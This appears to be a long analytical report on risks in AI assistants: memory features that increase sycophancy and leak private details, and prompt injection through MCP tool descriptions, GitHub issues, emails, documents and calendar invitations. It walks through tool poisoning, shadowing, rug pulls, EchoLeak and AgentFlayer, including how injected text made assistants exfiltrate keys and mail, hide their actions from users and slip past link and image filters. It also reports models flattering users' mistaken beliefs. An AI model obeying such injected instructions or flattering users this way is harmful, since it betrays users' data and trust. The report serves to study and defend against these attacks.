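In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at US colleges send their everyday questions to a chatbot for two weeks, an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't say or suggest that the user had done something wrong. The models answered without context, with a participant's full chats, or with a short memory profile that a model had extracted from those chats.

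| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Estimated change with full chats | Estimated change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |

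For the first three models in the table, the short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it was based on. Jain and colleagues suggest that instructions to personalise the answer, which came with the profile, may matter more than the facts about the user. The judge was another model, GPT-4o, which agreed with the majority of human annotators in 81.5% of a sample, so small differences mean little, but errors by the judge can't explain a rise of 33 or 45 points.

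In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) suggest another reason why a summary might do more harm than a full record. They wrote simulated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality, then asked a model a related question. The model had either the whole conversation or notes extracted from it by one of three commercial memory systems. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the user's mistaken one 5.7% of the time with the whole conversation and 41.2% of the time with notes from Mem0, one of the memory systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2%. The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

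The notes tended to keep the user's claims and drop the assistant's objections. When the simulated user admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%, and when the user had been right, memory often corrected a model that was wrong at first. Memory systems pull models towards whatever the notes contain. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use different memory systems from Mem0 and the others, and Anthropic's tests for over-accommodation may have caught this problem in its own product. But ChatGPT's summary of past chats is also a condensed record, and nobody outside OpenAI can check what it leaves out.

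Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models by placing between 4 and 16 invented memories in a system prompt modelled on ones extracted from real assistants. In half the models, memories led to sycophantic answers on at least 97% of the relevant test cases. The median failure rate was 53% for cross-domain leakage, in which a memory from one part of life distorts an answer about another. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 4% of the leakage cases and 59% of the sycophancy cases. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 18% and 87.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro 59.5% and 100%.

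The researchers searched for cases that made models fail, and counted a case as failed if any of three answers was bad, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. The comparisons between conditions are more useful. When the researchers swapped memories at random between cases, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so the particular memories were causing the leakage. They also tried giving the model only memories that closely matched the question. At the strictest setting, leakage fell from 50% to zero, but the model then failed to use relevant memories properly 97% of the time, up from 20%.

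An assistant can also pass a remembered fact to the wrong person. CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues, gives a model a fictional user's stored details and a task such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a model that includes the user's medical history in the loan application. Leading models disclosed inappropriate details at rates of up to 69%, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026). The risk can grow with use. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, had leaked about 26% of the details in one measure after 48 tasks. Extra training kept the figure below 5%, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem if they measure it.

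### Harmful beliefs and wellbeing

The most serious concern is that an assistant that remembers and agrees with a user might strengthen the user's delusion over weeks. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) argues that personalised chatbots and vulnerable users can amplify each other's beliefs, and simulates this with a user who suspects their colleagues of excluding them from lunch. Research on real conversations is consistent with this concern. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed over 390,000 messages from 19 people and found that users had strong but brief effects on the chatbot, while the chatbot's own earlier messages had the greatest influence on what it wrote later. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes users who made up rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot's memory between sessions.

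This evidence comes from conversations and simulations. No experiment here compares similar users with memory on and off, so the evidence doesn't show how much a memory feature adds, and such an experiment would be hard to run ethically. There is still reason to expect some effect. If a chatbot's earlier statements keep a delusion going within a chat, starting a new chat would interrupt it, unless the product carries a summary across. The users with the rituals were trying to do by hand what memory does automatically.

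Developers have said little about memory and wellbeing that outsiders can check. Anthropic's claim to have tested wellbeing conversations is the most specific. OpenAI's launch post and later updates discuss bias and sensitive information but not sycophancy or emotional reliance, though OpenAI may have addressed those elsewhere. Turning off ChatGPT's memory doesn't stop every use of past context. According to OpenAI's current help page, ChatGPT may still use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, which could help someone in crisis.

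### How far user control reaches

Developers usually respond to worries about memory by saying that users are in control. OpenAI used the phrase "You're in control" in its 2024 post and again in the 2025 updates. Axios reported that Anthropic told users they could see exactly what Claude remembers and edit it. ChatGPT users do largely control their saved memories, since they can read or delete each one or turn the feature off.

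Willison wrote that the old notes had kept him in control and that the new chat history feature "removes that control completely". He could still switch the feature off, so this was an overstatement, but he could no longer pick out one item from the summary. He also found that archiving a chat kept it from influencing later ones. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists archived chats among the places a user must clear to remove a piece of information, so archiving may no longer work. In August 2025 OpenAI added a setting Willison had asked for, which keeps memory within a single project.

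The help page describes several steps for fully removing a fact from ChatGPT's memory. The user has to find it in the memory summary, the saved memories, every chat where it came up, uploaded files and connected apps. The summary is high-level and omits some of what ChatGPT can draw on. The "Don't mention this again" option reduces references to a fact without deleting its source. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Turning chat history off schedules the information derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but the chats remain, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

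OpenAI now lets users see some of the sources behind a personalised answer, which would have helped Willison explain his unexpected road sign. The list may still omit factors that shaped the answer. OpenAI is more cautious with health organisations. Its newer, continually updated memory is off in ChatGPT for Healthcare unless an administrator enables it, and OpenAI tells these customers not to enter patient information when using it.

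Viewing and deleting memories also works poorly against an attacker, because users have to notice a false memory before they can remove it. Users who read the "memory updated" notice have a fair chance of catching a planted note, but a false detail that enters through a past chat may never appear as a separate item. On some plans, memory can now also draw on email from connected accounts such as Gmail, so the summary may be based partly on messages the user didn't write.

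## 2024 to 2026: Model Context Protocol support

In 2023 each developer had its own way of connecting an assistant to outside services. Plugins worked only in ChatGPT, and Bard Extensions connected only to Google's products. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets assistants find and call outside tools.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an assistant. Once a company has written one, any assistant that supports the protocol can use it. OpenAI had approved the plugins in its store, but anyone can publish an MCP server, and users can combine servers from several authors in one conversation.

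### How a server's tools reach the model

The Model Context Protocol specification distinguishes the host, the client and the server. The host is the application a person uses, such as ChatGPT or Claude's desktop app, and the client is a component inside the host that communicates with a server. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Anthropic first designed the protocol for a single application connecting to a server on the same computer. Hosts can now also connect over the internet to remote servers controlled by the servers' operators.

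The client first asks the server for its list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of the inputs it accepts, and the host adds this list to the model's context. After that, an MCP tool works like any other, except that the client sends the call to a server that someone else may run, and the result comes back through the client. The host may ask the user to approve a call before the client sends it.

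As with plugins, a tool's description affects when the model uses it, so server authors write descriptions to influence that use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, a guide to connecting MCP servers to ChatGPT, advises them to include "Use this when…" guidance, note cases where the model shouldn't use the tool, and discourage the use of ChatGPT's built-in tools where those would be wrong. Authors can also supply instructions for the whole server, such as the order in which to call its tools.

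A model that follows a tool description is therefore working as intended. But the description is ordinary text in the model's context, and its format doesn't distinguish guidance on using the tool from an instruction to do something else. Security researcher Beurer-Kellner (2025) argues that descriptions need the same scrutiny as user input and untrusted code, especially because users rarely see them.

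### Anthropic's warnings

In the overview of the first Model Context Protocol (2024) specification, Anthropic warned that the protocol opened "arbitrary data access and code execution paths". It told hosts to get a user's explicit consent before sharing data with a server or running a tool. The Model Context Protocol (2024) page on tools advised clients to show users a tool's inputs before sending them, to prevent "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". Anthropic had identified one of the main routes for stealing data through MCP before anyone demonstrated it.

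Anthropic also wrote in the overview that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." It left the design of consent screens and access controls to implementors, the developers who build hosts and servers.

Under the four-part test, these pages name the feature and describe several risks, though neither page mentions prompt injection. They report no testing. The disclaimer partly meets the requirement to state what risk remains, since it explains what the protocol won't do for developers. It is much less informative for Claude users, because the specification doesn't describe how Claude behaves when a server is hostile.

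In 2025 Anthropic also let Claude connect to remote servers. It is unclear whether the company published any test results with that launch. The Claude help page that Privacy International quotes leaves the monitoring to users and lists data that arrives through MCP among the data that could leak.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

On 1 April 2025, the Zurich security company Invariant Labs showed that a hostile server could hide instructions in a tool's description, where the model reads them and the user normally doesn't. The company's *MCP Security Notification* (2025), by Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, calls this attack tool poisoning.

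The researchers tested the attack on Cursor, a popular coding assistant. They connected it to a server with a tool for adding two numbers and hid instructions in the tool's description. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor read private login keys and a file that can hold the passwords for the user's other MCP servers, and sent their contents to the attacker's server as an extra input to the adding tool.

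Cursor asked for approval before running the tool, but its confirmation screen showed a simplified tool name and hid the full input, even in the expanded view. The user therefore approved what looked like an addition. Anthropic had tried to address this risk by advising clients to show tool inputs, but Cursor followed that advice only in part.

In a second demonstration, the attack worked without the user running the malicious tool. The researchers connected Cursor to both their own server and a trusted one that could send email. Their adding tool's description included false information about how the email tool worked, and Cursor then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user named a different recipient. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. A harmless version occurred in 2023, when the AMZPRO plugin's description changed the language of ChatGPT's answers in conversations that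 never used the plugin.

A server can also show harmless tool descriptions until the user approves it and then replace them with malicious ones, which the researchers call a rug pull. Combined with shadowing, this could let an attacker redirect a trusted tool without the malicious tool appearing in the user's log of actions.

Invariant Labs showed that the attacks can work but gave no success rates. It tested them only on Cursor, although it also named Anthropic, OpenAI and Zapier as susceptible. The company sells security tools for AI agents, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but its main recommendations don't depend on its products. It recommends that clients show users the full tool descriptions, pin the approved version of each tool so that later changes can be detected, and set stricter limits on the data that can pass between servers.

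### The GitHub server case

Tool poisoning requires a malicious server, but in May 2025 Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited*, by Marco Milanta and Beurer-Kellner, showed that an attack could also work through a non-malicious one. It concerns the official GitHub server, which gives assistants access to a user's public and private code repositories.

Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. In the demonstration, an attacker filed one containing hidden instructions. The repository's owner then asked Claude, through its desktop app, to look at the open issues. Claude read the attacker's issue, fetched information from the owner's private repositories and put it into a proposed change to the public one, where anyone could read it. The information included the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. All of it belonged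 to a demonstration account.

Willison (2025), in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, recognised the "lethal trifecta" in a single MCP server: access to private data, exposure to strangers' text and a way to publish. Rehberger's 2023 attack on plugins had used one plugin to read the mail and another to send it out.

The researchers stressed that the server's code had no flaw and GitHub could not fix the problem alone. A public issue has to be readable, and a useful coding assistant needs to propose changes. The danger came from letting one session move from public to private repositories and back. They recommended giving an assistant access only to the repositories it needs and limiting each session to one of them.

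Claude's desktop app asked users to confirm each tool call by default. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that developers can avoid the attack by carefully checking each action, but that the researchers suspected many choose "always allow". That would be consent fatigue, though the demonstration did not measure it.

### ChatGPT's developer mode

OpenAI had adopted MCP by March 2025, as slyracoon23 (2025) noted in a blog post on tool poisoning. Support began with its developer tools. On 10 September 2025, OpenAI added full MCP support to ChatGPT, covering read and write actions, through a setting called developer mode. VentureBeat reported that developer mode was available to Plus and Pro subscribers, at $20 and $200 a month.

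OpenAI called developer mode "powerful but dangerous" and said it was meant for developers who knew how to set up and test connections safely. It warned of prompt injection, mistaken write actions that could destroy data, and malicious servers that try to steal information. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT asked for separate confirmation before each write action.

The warning meets the requirements to name the feature and describe its risks. Calling the feature "dangerous" also indicates that a serious risk remains, but the warning does not explain which protections are likely to fail. It includes no test results, so a subscriber could not tell how often ChatGPT resisted a poisoned description.

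OpenAI addressed the warning to developers but sold access by subscription. In meetpateltech's Hacker News thread *ChatGPT Developer Mode*, Willison called the feature dangerous and wondered how many people would switch it on without understanding the risks. He acknowledged that OpenAI had given plenty of warnings but doubted people would pay much attention to them. Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails* reports that a researcher demonstrated this attack two days after the launch, using OpenAI's own Google connectors.

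Business customers got extra protection. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*, only the owner or administrator of a business workspace can add a custom MCP server, which helps keep ordinary employees from accidentally connecting unvetted ones. The whitepaper tells administrators to monitor for prompt injection, and each user must still link their own account. Plus subscribers have no administrator, so they have to vet servers themselves. The whitepaper describes developer mode as "powerful" but does not call it "dangerous".

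### Hints about risk that come from the server

To identify which tools can change something and so need confirmation, ChatGPT's developer mode relies partly on annotations, which are short labels in a tool's definition. The protocol's maintainers added them in March 2025. One label marks a tool as read-only and another marks it as destructive. OpenAI says ChatGPT respects the read-only label and treats any tool without it as a write action.

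However, the server's author supplies the label. The Model Context Protocol (2025) rules that introduced annotations require clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the maintainers gave the example of a server that labels a tool read-only and then deletes the user's files. If ChatGPT treats every server a user adds as trusted, a false label could get a tool past the default confirmation in developer mode. The maintainers wrote that most clients do treat installation as the sign of trust.

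An accurate read-only label does little to show whether a tool can be used to steal data. A search tool may change nothing, but its operator receives whatever the model searches for. Invariant's adding tool stole data in the same way, through its input. A rule that requires confirmation only for write actions would miss this, as OpenAI's rule for plugins missed Rehberger's theft of email in 2023.

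The maintainers acknowledged that annotations don't make a model resist prompt injection, and wrote that a developer who needs a guarantee against data theft should use network controls or a sealed environment. They also argued that risk depends on the whole session, because a tool that searches email may be safe alone but dangerous in combination with a tool that can post to the web. Five proposals for new annotations were open at the time, including one from GitHub and OpenAI for trust and sensitivity labels. Two of them, including the GitHub and OpenAI proposal, were still drafts in a later Model Context Protocol list of proposals under discussion.

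### Support from Google and Microsoft

Google and Microsoft also supported MCP, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog carried statements from both for the protocol's July 2026 release. A Google Cloud engineer called the new version a "robust, secure, and extensible foundation". A Microsoft vice-president called MCP foundational to Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications, and said it had let Microsoft grow from dozens of integrations to thousands. Neither endorsement includes a risk assessment. It is unclear what either company disclosed when it first supported MCP.

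Microsoft has also published *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification dated July 2025 for a gateway outside the model that sits between assistants and servers, intercepts tool calls, scans responses and detects changed tool definitions. Such a gateway would mainly help organisations with staff to run it.

The same blog post reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries for building clients and servers. That number includes automated downloads, so it isn't a count of users, but it shows how much software now depends on the protocol's design choices.

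### When a tool list changes

A server may change its tools at any time. Under the specification, a server that offers change notices should send one when its tool list changes. Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, checked the ten official SDKs against this and the protocol's other rules. The TypeScript SDK sends the notice when a developer updates a tool. The Python SDK has a function for sending the notice, but adding or changing a tool doesn't trigger that function. A server built with the Python SDK can therefore replace a harmless description with a harmful one without alerting the client. When the researchers reported this, the protocol's security team agreed that servers should declare such changes as a best practice.

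The notice is useful for honest servers, but fixing the Python kit would not stop a malicious one, because the server itself sends the notice and an attacker can choose not to. To catch a dishonest server, the client has to compare each new description with the version the user approved. Schneider, citing Elastic Security Labs, writes that most clients don't ask for approval again when a description changes. He also points out that the operator of a remote server can change its tool list at any time without the victim doing anything.

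The study's wider numbers should be treated with caution. Yang and colleagues searched the code with help from a language model and flagged 1,270 missing rules across the ten kits. A similar process classified 1,265 of them as exploitable, which suggests it did little to separate dangerous gaps from harmless ones. When three experts checked a sample of 20 flagged gaps in the Python kit, 7 were false alarms. The reports the researchers submitted fared better, with 20 of 26 acknowledged and 5 marked as high priority.

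### Demonstrations and real abuse

Most of this evidence comes from researchers who attacked their own accounts. Invariant's attacks on Cursor and Claude were demonstrations, as was a later attack on Microsoft's Azure DevOps server. According to Adversa AI's *Top MCP security resources* (2026), the Azure DevOps attack was enough to hijack a code-review agent and take data from internal wikis.

There are some signs of real attackers. Adversa AI reports that the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet attacks, counted MCP probes from 49 addresses in two weeks of ordinary server logs. The probes show that people were looking for MCP servers, but not that they stole anything. The security company Corgea lists a "poisoned Postmark MCP package" among the incidents of 2025. This is the clearest case of a malicious published server, although the listing doesn't show how many people it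 affected. Corgea's list also includes the GitHub case, which was a demonstration.

A malicious published server can do harm without manipulating the model. Someone who installs one to handle email, for example, gives it the content of each message and often the account's login details. An update can also turn a safe package into a harmful one. Software packages have long carried these risks, but MCP makes it easier for people who aren't programmers to run into them.

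The small number of confirmed cases is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that attacks are rare. In Invariant's email demonstration, the changed recipient appeared only in the details of the tool call, so a victim of the same attack might not notice it.

### How far the protocol binds clients

The Model Context Protocol specification uses keywords from internet standards, which have their formal meaning only when capitalised. "MUST" marks an absolute requirement, and "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that developers may ignore for good reason. The table shows how the current version words its main safety rules, including those on the tools page.

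| Rule | Applies to | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Validate tool inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls | Servers | MUST |
| Treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Clients | MUST |
| Keep a person in the loop who can refuse tool calls | Applications | SHOULD |
| Show users the inputs before sending them to a server | Clients | SHOULD |
| Announce a changed tool list | Servers that offer notices | SHOULD |
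| Get explicit consent before running any tool | Hosts | "must", in lower case |

The rule on consent is the most important for users, but it is not formally binding. The binding rule on trust covers annotations. The description, which carried Invariant's attacks, is subject only to an uncapitalised "should" on treating it as untrusted. Mohiuddin claims in an internet draft that the specification has no normative security requirements. The first two rows show that this is too strong, but it is nearly true of consent. The same pattern holds across the June 2025 version, where Yang and colleagues found that only 59 of 275 rules were unconditional requirements.

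Even a "MUST" depends on developers choosing to comply. The maintainers have made compliance a little easier to check. A November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) set up formal governance and ranked SDKs by how well developers support and maintain them, and the maintainers invited Yang and colleagues to contribute their tool to conformance testing.

The July 2026 revision strengthened the login rules. Clients must check which service issued a login code, when the code includes that information, and must not reuse credentials with a different service (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Web requests now carry the tool's name in a header, so a company's gateway can block a call without reading its contents. Clients that want change notices have to ask for them. The revision's changes do not limit what a server may write in a description.

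Adversa AI said the revision mainly hardened authorisation, while SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* reported that it moved critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. Both can be right, since a gateway that can enforce rules helps only if someone sets it up. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) gives the maintainers' advice on this work, but it is aimed mainly at developers, server operators and security professionals, not at ChatGPT subscribers.

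### Does the risk belong to whoever connects a server?

The best defence of the protocol is that MCP only sets the format of messages between programs. It cannot detect what else is in a model's context, or whether a sentence in a bug report is a malicious instruction. The GitHub case supports this view, since the server worked correctly and the danger came from the combination of access rights. Making every recommendation compulsory could also backfire. A server with a fixed set of tools doesn't need to send notices of tool changes, and a company running its own servers behind a login may not need the same approval screens as someone trying out a stranger's server.

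The defence is much weaker for the companies that make the assistants. Consumers see a button in ChatGPT or Claude rather than the protocol, and the company decides what happens when they press it. It can show a tool's full description, display every input before sending it, and ask for approval again when the tool changes. It can also require confirmation even when an unknown server labels a tool read-only. The existing specification allows all of this.

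These companies also help write the rules. The group working on annotations includes people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and the Model Context Protocol maintainers note that such companies build both hosts and servers. The companies are therefore well placed to know that a warning to "implementors" applies largely to them.

Privacy International argues that the industry should settle who bears the risk of write access before it uses write access to sell tools. OpenAI's answer in developer mode was that users should know what they were doing. That is reasonable for a programmer testing their own server, but a subscriber who wants ChatGPT to update a calendar would have to judge text they may never see.

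## 2025 to 2026: connectors to email, files and calendars

A connector lets an assistant read from, or act in, an outside service such as Gmail or Google Drive. During 2025 OpenAI opened ChatGPT's Gmail connector to individual subscribers as well as businesses. Linking an account takes a few clicks, while adding an MCP server to ChatGPT requires knowing what a server is. OpenAI now calls its connectors apps and distributes them through plugins. Google had already built similar links into Bard in 2023. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software, works on a company's own mail and files.

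### What a connection grants

To connect an account, a user signs in on the outside service's own page through OAuth, the login standard that some ChatGPT plugins used in 2023. The page lists the permissions, called scopes, that the assistant requests. If the user agrees, the service issues a token, a digital key that ChatGPT sends with each request, and ChatGPT never sees the password. OpenAI wrote in its June 2026 App Security Whitepaper that tokens also stay out of the model's context, which makes it harder for a prompt injection to steal one. An attacker therefore has to act through the assistant, within those scopes.

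ChatGPT requests a Gmail scope that Google describes as permission to read, compose and send email, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026). The scope excludes only permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. The calendar scope also allows more than reading, and only Google Contacts is read-only. Since 28 August 2026, users on most paid plans have been able to connect several Google accounts at once, so a single injected instruction could reach both a work inbox and a personal one.

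A workspace administrator can switch off individual actions, and ChatGPT requests the scopes needed for those that remain on, according to OpenAI's FAQ on Google apps. Approval settings determine when ChatGPT stops to ask the user. OpenAI's help page *Connected apps in ChatGPT* lists settings from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", which is available only for eligible apps or accounts. OpenAI warns that allowing all actions "carries elevated risk" because ChatGPT may act without another confirmation. By default, ChatGPT allows actions that OpenAI considers low-risk. Changing an approval setting does not reduce what the app can access.

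Most connectors search the outside service when the user asks something, and put only the relevant passages into the model's context. Sync connectors copy content into an encrypted search index in advance and update it every hour, which makes answers faster. Either each user authorises their own files, or an administrator authorises a company's files centrally. In the second case, OpenAI copies the access rights along with the text so that employees find only what they could already open. Syncing leaves more data with OpenAI but makes little difference to the risk of prompt injection, because text from the files enters the model's context either way.

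Disconnecting an account does not delete memories that ChatGPT has saved from it. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT may also use information from apps to inform its web searches. A detail from someone's mailbox could therefore shape a query to an outside search service even without an attacker.

OpenAI also let ChatGPT decide when to use some connectors. On 12 August 2025 it began bringing Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts into ordinary chats for Pro subscribers, as iThinkDifferent's *ChatGPT now connects to Gmail, Calendar and Contacts* (2025) reported. Search Engine Journal quotes OpenAI's announcement that ChatGPT would "automatically reference them when relevant", so users would not have to select them each time. A general question might now bring a stranger's email into the conversation even if the user wasn't thinking about their inbox. Carnegie Mellon University advises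 its users to turn off automatic use for all three services and to connect accounts only when they need them, partly because of prompt injection.

### An inbox that strangers can write to

An inbox can supply both the private data and the malicious instructions, whereas the instructions in Rehberger's 2023 attack came from a web page. The inbox holds years of private correspondence, and anyone who knows the address can send a message to it. The user does not have to open the attacker's message, because the assistant may read it while looking for something else.

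Calendars and shared files have the same weakness, though users can restrict them somewhat. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes three Google Calendar settings, which show invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds to the emailed invitation. Nassi, Cohen and Yair expect most people to keep the default, partly because Google warns that the known-sender setting may reveal to people that they are not in the user's contacts. That setting would also not block invitations from a known sender such as a spouse, a boss or a former friend.

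Developers often reassure customers that connectors respect existing permissions. OpenAI, for example, promises businesses that ChatGPT will see only what each person is allowed to access. These limits keep employees from using the assistant to see one another's data, but they don't stop prompt injection, because the assistant reads with the victim's access rights. An attacker with no access can still obtain the data by getting the assistant to pass it on.

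### What the developers published

ChatGPT's deep research, an agent that reads sources for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report, was the best-documented assistant feature to gain connectors. OpenAI launched it in February 2025 with a system card. Beebom's *ChatGPT Can Now Access Your Gmail and Record Meetings* reports that connectors arrived later, in beta. Plus subscribers could use Gmail, Google Drive and other services through deep research, while Team, Enterprise and Edu customers could also use some of these services in ordinary ChatGPT search.

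The beta was running by 18 June 2025, when the security company Radware reported an attack on deep research connected to Gmail. Deep research therefore gained access to mail and files after its system card was published, and within about four months of launch. It is unclear whether OpenAI revised the card or published separate tests of the connectors. The addition mattered because an agent built to open web pages could now also read private mail, some of it written by strangers. This gave it all three parts of the "lethal trifecta", which are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

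OpenAI announced general availability in *More ways to work with your team and tools in ChatGPT* (25 September 2025). The post covers new email and calendar connectors, synced sources, and ChatGPT's ability to choose a connector without the user turning it on in each chat. In it, OpenAI promises encryption, respect for permissions and new security certificates, but does not mention prompt injection, testing or remaining risk. The post meets only the first requirement of the four-part test. A help page may have carried a warning that day, but this is not established. The launch date is also slightly unclear, because TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* puts the end of the beta in December 2025.

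OpenAI had reason to mention prompt injection, because a researcher had demonstrated a calendar attack on its Google connectors on 12 September and Radware had published its attack on deep research on 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*. In its November 2025 post on prompt injection, OpenAI acknowledged that access to data in other apps brought new security challenges.

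OpenAI gave its fullest account in the whitepaper of June 2026, about nine months after general availability. The whitepaper describes adversarial training, controls on links, approval prompts and monitoring, and names one of the published attacks. It says OpenAI's training has "measurably increased resistance" to prompt injection, but the section on threats does not include the measurements.

Enterprise and Edu customers received more cautious defaults than individuals, at least at first. In September 2025 their connectors were off by default, and administrators controlled access. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*, a security vendor's guide, gives the same default for those plans and lists apps as on by default in Business workspaces. According to OpenAI's current help page, new Enterprise and Edu workspaces start with a selected set of apps on. Individual subscribers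 have always had to connect each account themselves, which is a safeguard, though nobody else reviews their choice.

Less is documented about the other assistants. Google's launch post for Bard Extensions, which gave Gemini's predecessor its first access to Gmail and Drive, covered only how Google handled the data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Microsoft 365 Copilot by mid-2024. PromptArmor's guide shows that administrators can switch Copilot's data sources on or off and limit who sees them during a staged rollout. It is unclear what tests of mail and file access Microsoft or Anthropic published when they first offered it.

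Microsoft had an early warning. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot from February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the victim's inbox and hide the results in a link. The data leaked only if the victim clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

### Six attacks

From June 2025, researchers published a series of attacks through email, files and calendars. The table gives the path of each one.

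| Attack | Way in | Data or device reached | Way out | What the user did | From report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Mail and files open to the user | Image address, relayed by a Microsoft Teams service | Asked Copilot a work question | January to May 2025 |
| Calendar invitations, Gemini | Invitation, email or shared file | Meeting titles, email subjects, location, camera, home devices | Phone's browser or Zoom | Asked about meetings, mail or files, usually then replied | 22 February 2025 to, at the latest, 26 June |
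| AgentFlayer, ChatGPT | Document | Login keys in Google Drive | Image address | Uploaded the document and asked for a summary | Fixed quickly; dates unclear |
| Calendar invitation, ChatGPT | Invitation | Email in Gmail | Unclear | Had connected Gmail and Calendar | Not established |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT deep research | Email | Personal details in Gmail | Web request from OpenAI's servers | Asked for research on their email | 18 June to early August 2025 |
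| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | Email or shared file | Connected accounts, chat history, memories | Web requests from OpenAI's servers | Asked for a Gmail task, or shared the file with ChatGPT | 26 September to 16 December 2025 |

#### EchoLeak

The security company Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, in January 2025. Unlike the 2024 flaw, it did not require the victim to click anything. An email from outside the company contained hidden instructions. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and leaked private details through an image address in its answer. The instructions told Copilot not to mention the email, so the failed image looked like an ordinary glitch to the user.

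The researchers got past three Microsoft defences: a classifier for prompt injection, a filter that removes outside links from answers, and a list of sites from which Copilot's page may load images. The list failed for much the same reason as Google's did with Bard in 2023, which is that one of the company's own approved services could pass a request on to an outside address.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both classified it as a network attack that needs no action by the user. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and customers did not have to do anything.

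Rehberger had taken a test email through ChatGPT plugins two years before EchoLeak, so Reddy and Gujral overstate its novelty when they call it the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft from a production AI system. Their argument for separating outside messages from internal documents in the context is stronger. They report that Microsoft's patches added options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some settings. Ignoring mail from outside the company makes an assistant safer but much less useful to someone who deals with customers.

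#### AgentFlayer

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on ChatGPT users who had connected Google Drive. A user uploads a document containing invisible text and asks for a summary. The text makes ChatGPT search the Drive for API keys, the codes that programs use to log in to other services, and send them out in an image address. OpenAI's 2023 check on image addresses blocked the first attempt. The researchers then found that ChatGPT accepted image addresses from a widely used cloud storage service whose customers can see the requests they receive.

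Accounts differ on how much the victim had to do. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that sharing the document with the victim was enough, because a later question about something else could lead ChatGPT to read it. In Zenity's own post, the user uploads the document. Zenity calls the attack zero-click, while Radware uses "one-click" for a similar attack in which the victim gives ChatGPT a malicious file. An attacker could reach more people if sharing is enough, since sharing a file is easier than persuading someone to upload it.

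The Decoder also reports that OpenAI quickly patched the specific flaw, and that the attack could take only small amounts of data, not whole documents. An API key is short enough to be taken this way, though, and it may open an account that holds far more data than the document it came from.

#### Calendar invitations

Nassi and colleagues tested whether an invitation, an email subject or the name of a shared file could take over Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. Their attacks worked when the user asked an ordinary question, such as what meetings they had that week. Gemini uses one main model to plan a task and specialised agents to carry out parts of it, such as reading the calendar or controlling devices at home. Google let only the main model start an agent and kept each agent's working context private. But the calendar agent still had to return the list of events to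 the main model, including the title the attacker had written, so the injected instructions reached the model that could start the other agents.

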